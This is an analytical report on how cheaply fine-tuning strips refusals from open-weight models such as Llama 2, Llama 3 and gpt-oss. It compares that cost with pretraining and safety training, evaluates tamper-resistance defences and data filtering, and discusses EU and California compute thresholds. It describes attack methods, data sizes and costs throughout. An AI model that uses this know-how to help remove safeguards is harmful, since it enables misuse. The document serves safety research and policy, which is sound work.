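### The ratios, step by step

Yang and colleagues needed at most one GPU-hour to remove the refusals of Llama 2 7B by full fine-tuning. They used A100s, as Meta did for pretraining, so the hours are directly comparable, and the ratio of pretraining to fine-tuning is at least 184,320 to 1. The token count suggests that the fine-tuning itself took only about 3.4 GPU-minutes, which would make the ratio about 3.3 million to 1.

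Lermen and colleagues report a cost rather than a time for Llama 2 70B. At $2 per GPU-hour, their $200 would buy 100 GPU-hours, about 1/17,000 of the 1,720,320 used to train the model. At $1.50, it would buy 133, or about 1/13,000. But the $200 covered more than one fine-tuning run. The 2.3 GPU-hours estimated earlier for a single efficient run are about 1/750,000 of the training total.

Meta used 6.4 million GPU-hours to train Llama 3 70B, about 8.5 million times the 0.75 GPU-hours Volkov used to remove its safety training. For Llama 3 8B, Meta used 1.3 million GPU-hours, about 15.6 million times Volkov's 5 GPU-minutes. Both ratios understate the difference in compute, because Meta used H100s, which do more work per hour than Volkov's A100.

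The H100's peak speed is 3.2 times the A100's, but each H100 did only about twice as much work per hour in Meta's training runs. Dividing the total training computation by the reported GPU-hours gives about 136 teraFLOP per second per GPU for Llama 2 70B and 273 for Llama 3 70B. The fairest correction is to estimate how long pretraining Llama 3 would have taken on A100s at 40% utilisation. This gives 14 million GPU-hours for the 70B model and 1.6 million for the 8B model, which makes the ratio of fine-tuning to pretraining GPU-hours about 1 to 19 million for both.

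| Model | Removal time | Pretraining hours for each hour of removal, as reported | The same, with both on A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | At most 1 hour | At least 184,320 | No change |
| Llama 2 70B | 100 hours, from $200 at $2 | 17,000 | No change, if removal used an A100 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5 minutes | 15.6 million | 19 million |
| Llama 3 70B | 45 minutes | 8.5 million | 19 million |

### Why model size cancels out

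The two Llama 3 ratios agree after the correction because a larger model costs more to pretrain and more to fine-tune in the same proportion. Suppose full fine-tuning on R tokens removes the refusals of a model with N parameters, and pretraining used P tokens. The 6ND rule gives

removal ÷ pretraining = 6NR ÷ 6NP = R ÷ P

The number of parameters cancels in the ratio of removal compute to pretraining compute. With one million tokens for removal and 15 trillion for pretraining, the ratio is 1 to 15 million for a Llama 3 model of any size. For a model with N parameters and R removal tokens, LoRA takes 4NR FLOPs instead of 6NR, so its ratio would be 1 to 22.5 million, or 1 to 15 million with activation recomputation.

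This assumes that a larger model doesn't need more training examples to lose its refusals. Hossain and colleagues' results for the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3 support that. It also assumes equal utilisation. A twentyfold overrun, like the largest in Feng's runs, would change a ratio of 1:15,000,000 to 1:750,000.

The ratio depends on how much text the developer used for pretraining. Removing refusals with one million tokens gives a ratio of 1 to 2 million for Llama 2 and 1 to 15 million for Llama 3. The ratios differ because Llama 3's pretraining used 7.5 times as much text, and they would differ by the same amount if Meta had given both models identical safety training.

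The reported ratios for the two 70B models differ by a factor of about 1,100 when both are calculated in A100-hours. Llama 3's larger pretraining run accounts for a factor of 8. The remaining factor of about 133 comes from the difference between the 100 hours reported for one model and the 45 minutes reported for the other. Much of that difference comes from what the $200 covered, not from changes in the models.

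### What the safety training cost

Volkov instead compares his short runs with the work of the hundreds of people Meta hires to assess its models' answers. This sets removal against the safety training it undoes, which costs much less than pretraining. Developers don't usually report that cost separately, so outsiders have to estimate it from the amounts of data and the training settings.

Touvron and colleagues write that Llama 2-Chat took several months of research and "significant computational and annotation resources". They give no total in GPU-hours or dollars, but the table gives compute estimates for several stages of the 70B model's training, assuming A100s at 40% utilisation. Most of these stages taught helpfulness and safety together.

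| Stage | What the paper gives | Estimated A100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 27,540 examples, two passes | 26, at 500 tokens per example |
| Training a reward model | 1.4 million pairs of answers, about 800 tokens for each answer with its conversation | 2,100 for one pass, if the reward model also had 70B parameters |
| Final reinforcement learning | 200 to 400 rounds of about 330 seconds | 18 to 37 for each GPU used |

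The paper doesn't give the number of GPUs used for reinforcement learning. This stage would have taken 1,800 to 3,700 GPU-hours with 100 GPUs, or 18,000 to 37,000 with 1,000. Even the highest figure is about 2% of the GPU-hours Meta used to pretrain the model. The table also leaves out a lot of work. Meta trained five successive versions by reinforcement learning, and for most of them it generated several answers to each prompt with the 70B model and used a reward model to select the best.

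One of Meta's experiments helps show how much of this was for safety. The researchers trained six versions of the model, each with about 900,000 helpfulness examples and between zero and about 100,000 safety examples. As they added safety data, the average safety score rose considerably and the average helpfulness score stayed the same. If each safety example had 800 tokens, training a 70B model on all 100,000 twice would take about 150 A100-hours, or $300 at $2 an hour.

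By this estimate, the compute spent directly on safety examples is about 1/11,500 of the compute spent on pretraining. An efficient removal run would take 2.3 GPU-hours, about 1/65 of the safety training's total. Lermen and colleagues' entire $200 budget would be two-thirds of the cost of the safety training. Safety training also needs very little compute, so the large gap between removal and pretraining is almost no help in judging how removal compares with safety training.

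### The cost of people

Annotators probably cost more than computing. They wrote the prompts as well as comparing the responses, and the conversations averaged 3.9 turns. If each comparison took three minutes and annotators cost $15 an hour, the 1.4 million comparisons would take 71,000 hours and cost about $1.1 million. If a tenth of the comparisons concerned safety, the same share as in the experiment, those would cost about $106,000.

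Red-teaming would add to this. More than 350 testers, including specialists in cybersecurity, law and election fraud, searched for weaknesses. If each worked ten hours at $60 an hour, their time would cost $210,000. Meta also had three people rate each model's answers to about 2,000 adversarial prompts, for almost 6,000 ratings per model.

On these assumptions, the safety comparisons and red-teaming together cost about $316,000. The example removal project priced earlier cost $686.50, including data and labour, or roughly 1/460 as much. The wages and working times behind the $316,000 are guesses, and the example used Llama 3 rather than Llama 2, so the ratio could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Even then, the gap would be thousands of times smaller than for pretraining, where the ratio was 1 to 19 million. Meta could also spread the $316,000 across all its Llama 2 models, whereas an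 attacker has to alter each model separately.

Safety work also takes time, and spending more money can't easily shorten it. Meta used over a million GPU-hours to pretrain a 34B version of Llama 2 but didn't release it with the other sizes because the company hadn't had enough time to red-team it.

Less is public about later models. Meta reports that Llama 3's fine-tuning data included more than 10 million examples annotated by people, but does not give the share devoted to safety. At the same illustrative 75 cents each, 10 million examples would cost $7.5 million. Training the 70B model on them once, at 500 tokens per example, would take about 4,700 A100-hours, or 1/3,000 of the time needed for pretraining.

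*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta continued to collect human preferences in rounds and that annotators sometimes edited the better answer to improve it. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), which compares how developers describe their training data, found a count of preference comparisons for Llama 2 but only general statements for Llama 3. The Llama 3.1 model card mentions more than 25 million model-generated examples, each of which probably cost far less than human work. The European Open Source AI Index found no disclosure of the fine-tuning data for Llama 3.3.

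### Which comparison answers which question

The ratio of fine-tuning cost to pretraining cost shows how much an attacker saves by downloading a model instead of building one. Meta notes in its model cards that others don't need to repeat the pretraining because it released the models openly, which benefits researchers and small companies as well as attackers. Pretraining a model with the abilities of Llama 3 70B would take millions of dollars' worth of GPU time, but someone who wants those abilities without the refusals can alter the released model for a few dollars.

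The same ratio is not evidence that safety training is especially weak, because harmless fine-tuning produces similar ratios. Stanford's Alpaca team taught the first 7B Llama to follow instructions in 24 GPU-hours. Pretraining that model on 1 trillion tokens would take about 93,000 A100-hours at 40% utilisation, a ratio of about 1 to 3,900.

Comparing the cost of safety training with the cost of removing it shows how unequal the costs are for developers and attackers. This matters to a developer deciding whether to spend more on the same kind of training. If twice as many annotators and examples made refusals only slightly harder to remove, the extra money would buy little protection against someone with the weights. But safety training also affects how a model responds to the many people who use it as released, and its value to them doesn't depend on the cost of removal.

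Comparing removal with other fine-tuning jobs gives better evidence that refusals are weak, because these figures don't depend on the size of the pretraining run. Yang and colleagues removed refusals with 100 examples, while the LIMA experiment used 1,000 to turn a base model into a fairly capable chat model. Meta used several thousand written safety demonstrations and about 100,000 further safety examples to add refusals. Removing refusals thus seems to take less data than teaching a model either to chat or to refuse. These figures aren't strict minimums, however, since no one showed that Meta or the LIMA experiment needed all of its examples.

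The absolute cost matters more than any of these ratios to someone deciding whether to attack a model. Suppose better safety training raised the compute needed to remove refusals from Llama 3 70B to 1,000 A100-hours. At $2 an hour, removal would cost $2,000 instead of $1.50, which could deter a casual user but not a well-funded group. The ratio to pretraining would still be about 1 to 14,000, close to the ratio calculated from Lermen and colleagues' $200 figure for Llama 2 70B.

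## How far defences have raised the cost

The published runs that remove refusals take so little time because they only give access to knowledge the model already has. If a developer leaves a subject out of the pretraining text, an attacker has to train the model on that subject, which takes much more text and therefore more compute. Researchers have tried both making refusals harder to remove and keeping knowledge out, with very different results.

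O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, showed the difference between suppressed and missing knowledge without using any harmful text. They fine-tuned several models on general text unrelated to biology, then tested their knowledge of the science behind biological threats. Models that had learned the subject in pretraining and then been trained to suppress it quickly recovered their knowledge. Models that had read little or nothing about the subject did not improve. Since the new text taught no biology, the models that recovered must have had the knowledge all along.

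### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

Most defences leave the knowledge in the model and try to make its refusals harder to remove. Researchers call them alignment-stage defences because the developer applies them before release, during safety training or just after it.

Some of these defences train the model against simulated attacks. The developer simulates a short harmful fine-tuning run, measures how much damage it does, and adjusts the parameters so that a similar run would do less. After many repetitions, harmful fine-tuning should make slow progress. TAR, one of the best-known defences, works roughly like this.

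Other defences target the model's activations, which are the intermediate results of its calculations. In circuit breaking, the developer trains the model on both harmless and harmful examples. The goal is to keep the activations for harmless text unchanged while moving those for harmful text in a direction unrelated to the original one, so that the model can no longer use them to write a coherent answer. In latent adversarial training, the developer disturbs the activations to push the model towards harmful output, and trains it to behave well anyway.

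Researchers usually measure resistance in steps, or parameter updates. According to Casper and colleagues, papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the best defences resist only several hundred steps when other researchers test them. At the step size O'Brien's team used, about 30,000 tokens, full fine-tuning of a 7B model for 500 steps would take about 1.4 A100-hours and cost less than $3.

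### How the defences did in TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench because each defence paper had used its own attacks and measures of success, so the claims could not be compared. Two of its nine kinds of tampering fine-tune the model on harmless data, six fine-tune it on harmful data, and one disturbs its activations without changing its parameters. After the most effective attack, each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT, even though the attack was allowed to reduce the model's ability by no more than 10%. The most damaging kind of tampering averaged 0.84 across the models, only 0.03 more than ordinary LoRA training on harmful examples, so an attacker gains little from elaborate methods.

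Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B that the developers of different defences had hardened and released. The model defended with CRL, a variant of circuit breaking, averaged 0.85 across the malicious attacks, the same as the undefended Llama. TAR did better, lowering the worst score by 0.12, but its model got only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Most of that gap came from wrong answers, though some arose because the model did not follow the requested answer format.

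The researchers also applied seven defences themselves to three models of about 8 billion parameters, using the settings each defence's developers recommended. Four of the defences changed the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks by no more than 0.04 on the Llama 3 chat model and Qwen3 8B. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to below 10%, but those models still scored at least 0.70 for harmfulness after the attacks. TAR lowered the Llama chat model's average harmfulness score from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two models.

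The defences were more useful against a weaker attack, which allowed at most 64 steps and used training data that was only 2% harmful. With carefully chosen settings, a defence called Booster reduced the score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3 8B. This could help a company that fine-tunes a model on data containing a few bad examples. But an attacker who holds the weights has no reason to stop at 64 steps. Neither of the two defences in this experiment kept the score below 0.82 against full-strength LoRA training, whatever the settings.

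TamperBench gives no prices, but even a search as thorough as the one Hossain's team ran would be cheap. If each of 40 trial runs used one million tokens, LoRA training on an 8B model would take about 2.9 A100-hours in total and cost less than $6 at $2 an hour. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, both listed for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, report that some of these defences also fail against methods that involve no training.

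### Keeping the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues instead trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered text. Their filter searched every document for technical terms from a list. The strictest version discarded any document containing at least two of them, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a more selective version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens, and trained another on the same amount of unfiltered text for comparison.

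The team measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. After they removed questions that could be answered from the choices alone, the unfiltered model got 43% right and the strictly filtered one 35%. In a harder format, where the choices are never shown side by side, the scores were 36% and 24%, and guessing gives 25%. The filtered model therefore did no better than chance in the harder format, but the unfiltered model was only 11 points above chance, which leaves a narrow range for observing any recovery. The two models' average scores on four general tests hardly differed.

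The researchers attacked the models with both full fine-tuning and LoRA, using 24,453 scientific papers about the subject filtered out of the original training data. Two passes through the papers took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models substantially resisted both methods throughout. The researchers report a more than tenfold improvement over circuit breaking and similar defences.

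O'Brien and colleagues compared their attack with ten earlier studies that had tried to recover similar knowledge, none of which had trained for more than 3,000 steps. Step counts exaggerate the difference in size, because some earlier teams processed more examples per step. The new attack processed 2.5 times as many examples as the largest earlier one.

### The price of the tested resistance

Training a 6.9B model on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP by the 6ND rule. An A100 at 40% utilisation would need about 28 hours, which costs about $55 at $2 an hour. The actual attacks took about 17 hours on two H200s, or 34 GPU-hours. An H200 at 40% utilisation would need about a quarter of those GPU-hours, so either the hardware was used inefficiently or some of the time went to testing. The table compares these figures with those for Volkov's removal of refusals from Llama 3 8B.

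| Training | Tokens | GPU time | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals from an 8B model, as timed | About 1.2 million (estimated) | 5 A100-minutes | $0.17 |
| 500 steps on a 6.9B model, estimated | 15 million | 1.4 A100-hours | $2.80 |
| 10,000 steps on a 6.9B model, estimated | 300 million | 28 A100-hours | $55 |
| 10,000 steps on a 6.9B model, as timed | 305 million | 34 H200-hours | $68 |

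The estimated $55 is about 330 times the cost of Volkov's run, a far larger increase than any alignment-stage defence has achieved in independent tests. It is still less than many people pay for a month of broadband. Even at $4 an hour for an H200, the timed run would cost $136. If a filtered 70B model resisted fine-tuning on the same amount of text, the compute would cost about $560.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not very much. Casper and colleagues write that thousands of steps "may only take minutes and cost tens of dollars". The dollar figure fits the estimate for 10,000 steps, but a run of that length would take longer, a little over an hour even on eight H200s at 40% utilisation.

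The tests stopped at 10,000 steps, so nobody knows how much more training would fully restore the missing knowledge. Pretraining one of these models took about 15,600 H100-hours, so an attacker who had the unfiltered text could train a replacement for about $31,000 at $2 an hour. That is a rough upper limit, so teaching this small model the subject probably costs between $55 and $31,000.

The $55 is a lower limit only for this type of training on this data. A better attack might succeed with less, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that other methods would probably draw out more than theirs did. They also built the defence they tested, and outside tests of earlier defences found them weaker than their developers had claimed. TamperBench could provide an outside test, but Hossain and colleagues have so far covered only defences based on refusal.

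### How much depends on the filter

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. One filter dropped whole documents, as O'Brien's did, and another hid only the medical words and phrases.

They then fine-tuned each model on medical text until it predicted the text as well as an unfiltered model did. For comparison, they did the same with a model that had learned medicine and then undergone unlearning, a type of training meant to erase knowledge. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained without medical documents needed only 1.5 times as many tokens as the unlearned model, while the one trained with medical words and phrases hidden needed 13 times as many.

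The factor of 1.5 is hard to reconcile with the tenfold improvement that O'Brien's team got from filtering documents. The studies differ in model size, subject, unlearning method and measure of success, and any of these could help explain the gap. Medicine is also a much broader subject than the biology of weapons, so ordinary documents that pass the filter may contain more of it.

Rathi and Radford report a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown", meaning that an unfiltered model could match the filtered model's poor performance on medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the pretraining compute. Because this figure compares pretraining compute, the token counts from fine-tuning are a better guide to the cost of an attack. By that measure, larger models need less retraining relative to their pretraining compute, and the resistance of unlearned models fell faster with size than that of filtered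 ones.

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that filtering takes the developer less than 1% of the FLOP used in training. Its share of GPU-hours may be larger, because the filtering occupied a cluster of 80 H100s for about a day and a half. That is up to 2,900 GPU-hours, or 18% of the GPU-hours used to pretrain one model, though the search for technical terms runs on CPUs and probably left many of the GPUs idle.

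### What filtering doesn't protect

An attacker may not need to train missing knowledge into the model, because supplying it in a passage with the question takes almost no compute. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models 1,000 questions, each with a passage containing the answer, and the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with passages.

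The defenders reply that someone who can already find the right passage gains little from a model that repeats it. Casper and colleagues add that human experts search the web more effectively than novices, so a model that lacks knowledge of a subject may also be worse at finding and using sources on complicated tasks. To their knowledge, no one has tested this directly in large models.

Filtering also seems to do little about harms that require no specialist knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested a 1.7B model that another team had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. It resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than an unfiltered version, and was more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply.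 A scam email needs no rare facts, so getting a model to write one still costs no more than removing its refusals.

### Data, skill and lost ability

Defenders also argue that compute is the wrong thing to count. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to become the main obstacle, and suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and consult experts to get it. The WMDP data sets and tests, which cover more than biology, cost over $200,000 to make, about 3,600 times the estimated compute bill for the attack. Dangerous material could be even harder to assemble than these harmless substitutes.

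That $200,000 is a weak guide to an attacker's costs, because it paid for test questions written by specialists as well as training text, and the biology text consisted of existing research papers. O'Brien and colleagues say the link between the effort put into a data set and its effect in fine-tuning is poorly understood, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether data is a real bottleneck. Data is less of a bottleneck for unlocking withheld knowledge, where around 100 examples have been enough.

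Someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the code and expertise to run 10,000, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, so requiring a longer run excludes few people for lack of technical skill. But choosing the right material and judging whether the model's answers are correct takes knowledge of the subject, which an attacker who lacks it can't easily get by renting more GPU time. Ten hours of help, at the $60 an hour assumed earlier for an engineer, would cost $600, more than ten times the $55.

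An attack can be less useful if the model loses ability, but Hossain and colleagues' results show that attackers can usually keep the loss small. When a defence causes a large loss, as TAR did on Llama 3 8B, the model is already less capable when the developer releases it, so every legitimate user is affected too.

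## What the cost figures mean for release decisions and compute thresholds in law

A few dollars of GPU time removes a model's refusals, and defences have added little to that cost, so a developer cannot rely on refusals once the weights are public. Several researchers argue that developers should therefore judge a planned release by what the model can do without refusals. Regulators in the European Union and legislators in California have instead classified altered models by the compute used to alter them, and removing refusals takes far too little compute to reach their thresholds.

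### The argument from cheap removal

If removing a model's safety training costs almost nothing, some people who want harmful answers will pay to do it or download a version that someone else has altered. The released model's refusal rate then describes only the unaltered copies. The developer also can't recall copies that people already have. Developers should therefore find out before release what a model can do with its refusals removed.

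Lermen and colleagues strongly recommend that developers test how a model behaves after adversarial fine-tuning before they release its weights. They note that Meta's Llama 2 paper doesn't address the possibility that someone might fine-tune the safety training away. Casper and colleagues made the same recommendation in March 2026, and added that testing only the released version weakens the incentive to build better safeguards, because a developer can get a good result with superficial ones. They knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. They also discuss staged release, in which a developer gives a limited group access first and watches for misuse.

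The cost figures alone are not enough to decide whether a developer should publish a model's weights. Anyone arguing for withholding them must also show that the altered model would let people do serious harm they couldn't otherwise do.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to answer that question before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe two kinds of malicious fine-tuning. In one, they used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks. In the other, they trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology, where it could use a web browser, and in cybersecurity, where it could use a terminal.

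OpenAI assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and a seven-figure budget for GPU time but could not train such a model from scratch. Even $1 million is 400,000 times Volkov's $2.50. This is the imagined attacker's budget, not what OpenAI spent, and it shows how much further these tests went than removing refusals.

In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from the browser. On a set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the experts' baseline of about 20%. It still fell short of the experts' 54% at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI had also roughly halved some biology data in pretraining. But the model did about as well as o4-mini, which had no such reduction, so this light filtering gave no visible protection.

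Fine-tuning barely helped in cybersecurity. The released model never refused in these tests, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. No version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

OpenAI's internal rules class a model as "High" capability in biology if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The company had placed its closed model o3 below that level. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. In separate tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average. Wallace and colleagues write that these results contributed to the decision to release the model.

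Matching o3 is limited reassurance, however, because o3 was close to the threshold. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's method, notes that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline in three of four biology tests. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for "High" capability in biology in advance, but did not disclose them, so outsiders can't check how much margin remained.

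The review was narrow. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and it did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it adopted nine of METR's 17. The assumptions about the attacker also excluded some routes to misuse, such as a biology company that retrains the model for legitimate work and then publishes the retrained model.

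### Replies to the argument

One reply is that risk should be measured against what people can already download. On most of the biology tests, Wallace and colleagues found another open-weight model that scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. They compared their fine-tuned model with other models they had not fine-tuned, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss adds. If an equally capable model is already public, withholding a new one protects very little. But a series of releases can reach a dangerous level even if each is only a small step beyond the last. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and want developers to consider the absolute risk as well.

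Cheap removal of safety training also matters less when the model could give little help to someone misusing it. Lermen and colleagues accepted that the misuse risk from the models of their time was limited, but that judgement soon goes out of date as models improve. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed system from July 2025, as "High" capability in biology. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months, which would put open-weight models at that level between January and July 2026. These dates are extrapolated from an average lag, not based on test results, but they make limited capability a weaker reason for reassurance than it was in 2023.

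Releasing model weights has benefits that a test of harmful capability doesn't measure. Casper and colleagues mention independent research and a wider distribution of power over the technology. For example, Yang, Lermen and Volkov could measure the cost of removing refusals from Llama models only because Meta had published the weights. A developer could accept the whole argument based on cheap removal and still decide that these benefits outweigh the risk.

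Refusals also still stop casual misuse. Someone who typed the biology questions into the released gpt-oss got no answers, and many people won't look any further. Lermen and colleagues withheld their altered weights, training data and exact method, so they evidently thought that a little inconvenience helps. But thousands of altered models are already available for download, so a user only has to search for one. Stopping casual misuse is a good reason to carry out safety training, but it doesn't make a low rate of harmful answers evidence of what a determined user could get.

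Henderson and colleagues advise policymakers to concentrate on how people use models, on sharing information and on reducing risk instead of on open weights, because customers can remove the refusals of closed models just as cheaply through the developer's own service. But the company running the service can still inspect the training data, withdraw the altered model and close the account, and a developer that publishes the weights can do none of these. Inspection is unreliable, since examples that look harmless can also remove refusals, but the company can withdraw the model and close the account without relying on it.

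### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, including technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Someone who modifies another company's model can become the provider of a new one. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which roughly means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than one third of the original training compute.

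The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026.

For Llama 3 70B, the 6ND rule gives

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

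The threshold is one third of that, or 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Volkov's 45-minute run on an A100 at 40% utilisation used about 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP, so the threshold is about 6.2 million times that amount. To reach it by full fine-tuning, a modifier would have to train the model on 5 trillion tokens. The largest attack tested on filtered models used 300 million tokens to teach them missing knowledge. Training a 70B model on that many tokens would take about 1/17,000 of the threshold compute.

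The hypothetical attacker in OpenAI's tests might not reach the threshold either. At $2 per A100-hour, $1 million buys 500,000 hours, about a ninth of the 4.7 million needed.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed limit would treat small and large models unequally. It acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and describes the criterion as primarily forward-looking. If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is instead one third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model.

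### California's $10 million threshold

California's *SB 1047*, a bill on the largest AI models, also used compute to separate minor alterations from new models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, so its thresholds never took effect. The final version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Fine-tuning such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model.

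Legal summaries disagree about whether models fine-tuned with compute below that level count as "derivatives" of the original. Foley (2024), describing the July version, says they do. Inside Global Tech gives that level as the minimum for a fine-tuned derivative. Foley's reading fits the rest of the bill better, because fine-tuning above that level produced a new covered model.

The table compares the thresholds with Volkov's run, assuming A100s at 40% utilisation and $2 an hour.

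| Run or threshold | FLOP | Multiple of Volkov's run | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkov's run on Llama 3 70B | 3.4 × 10^17 | 1 | $1.50 |
| EU fallback, model without systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 | 99,000 | $148,000 |
| EU, one third of Llama 3 70B | 2.1 × 10^24 | 6.2 million | $9.3 million |
| EU fallback, model with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | 9.9 million | $14.8 million |
| SB 1047, fine-tuning | 3 × 10^25 | 89 million | $134 million |

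At these prices, the $10 million condition in SB 1047 would have made little difference, because anyone who reached the compute limit would have spent far more. Reaching the limit on H100s, at the same hourly price and utilisation, would still have cost about $42 million.

Foley reads the bill as leaving the original developer responsible for cheap alterations. The bill barred developers from releasing a covered model or a derivative that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An early version went further and counted a dangerous capability even if it would appear only after fine-tuning, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. That provision is close to the argument from cheap removal. But Llama 3 70B would have been exempt from these duties, because its training compute was about one sixteenth of the 10^26 minimum.

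### Gap or purpose

Removing refusals for a few dollars takes far less compute than these thresholds, but whether that gap is a loophole depends on what the thresholds are for. The European Commission gives three reasons for treating those who modify a model on a large scale as providers: authorities and other companies need to know how the model has changed, the new training data raises copyright questions, and the original provider can't reasonably foresee the change in systemic risk. Removing refusals takes very little data, and any developer can foresee it because researchers have been publishing the method's results since 2023. By the Commission's reasoning, the original provider should include this risk in its assessment.

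Another part of the guidelines supports that reading. A provider can't avoid having its model classified as one with systemic risk by arguing that its safeguards make it safe. An open-source licence doesn't exempt such a model from the duties either.

A threshold low enough to include Volkov's run would make almost every company that adapts a model a provider, while someone planning a crime would have little reason to report the alteration. Regulators also could not tell a run's purpose from its compute, since Stanford's harmless Alpaca run took 32 times as many GPU-hours as Volkov's. The Act defines making a model available on the market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who uploads an altered model for free may fall outside the rules whatever the threshold.

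The Act still leaves a gap for mid-sized models. It presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities associated with systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B, at about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, is above that threshold, but Llama 3 70B is below it. Unless the Commission designates such a model individually, its original provider has no duty to assess systemic risk, and the person who removes its refusals doesn't become a provider. The gap becomes more serious as developers get more capability from the same training compute.

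The European Commission could close part of this gap without changing the AI Act. Its underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's systemic risk, and removing refusals could do that with almost no compute. But its FAQ says modifiers become providers only if they use more than a third of the original model's training compute, so the Commission is unlikely to apply the test this way for now. It can also order a provider to recall a model from the market, but for open weights the order would come after people had already downloaded copies.

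### Proposals in 2026

Recent measures and proposals concentrate on developers and hosts rather than on the people who alter models. In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release, focused on cyber capabilities. In July, a counter-terrorism specialist proposed that developers try to remove refusals from their own open-weight models and publish the results. If removal worked and the model was highly capable, the developer might restrict or cancel the release. He also wants companies that run models for paying customers to check who is using altered versions at scale.

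Checks on hosting platforms depend on recognising altered models. Casper and colleagues report that platforms such as Hugging Face can struggle to find models that break their rules, though researchers have begun to work out from the weights alone which model descends from which. Checks on companies that run models would reach a larger share of the people using the largest models, because those models need a server with several data-centre GPUs. An altered 8B model runs on a home computer, so its user doesn't need a company to run it.
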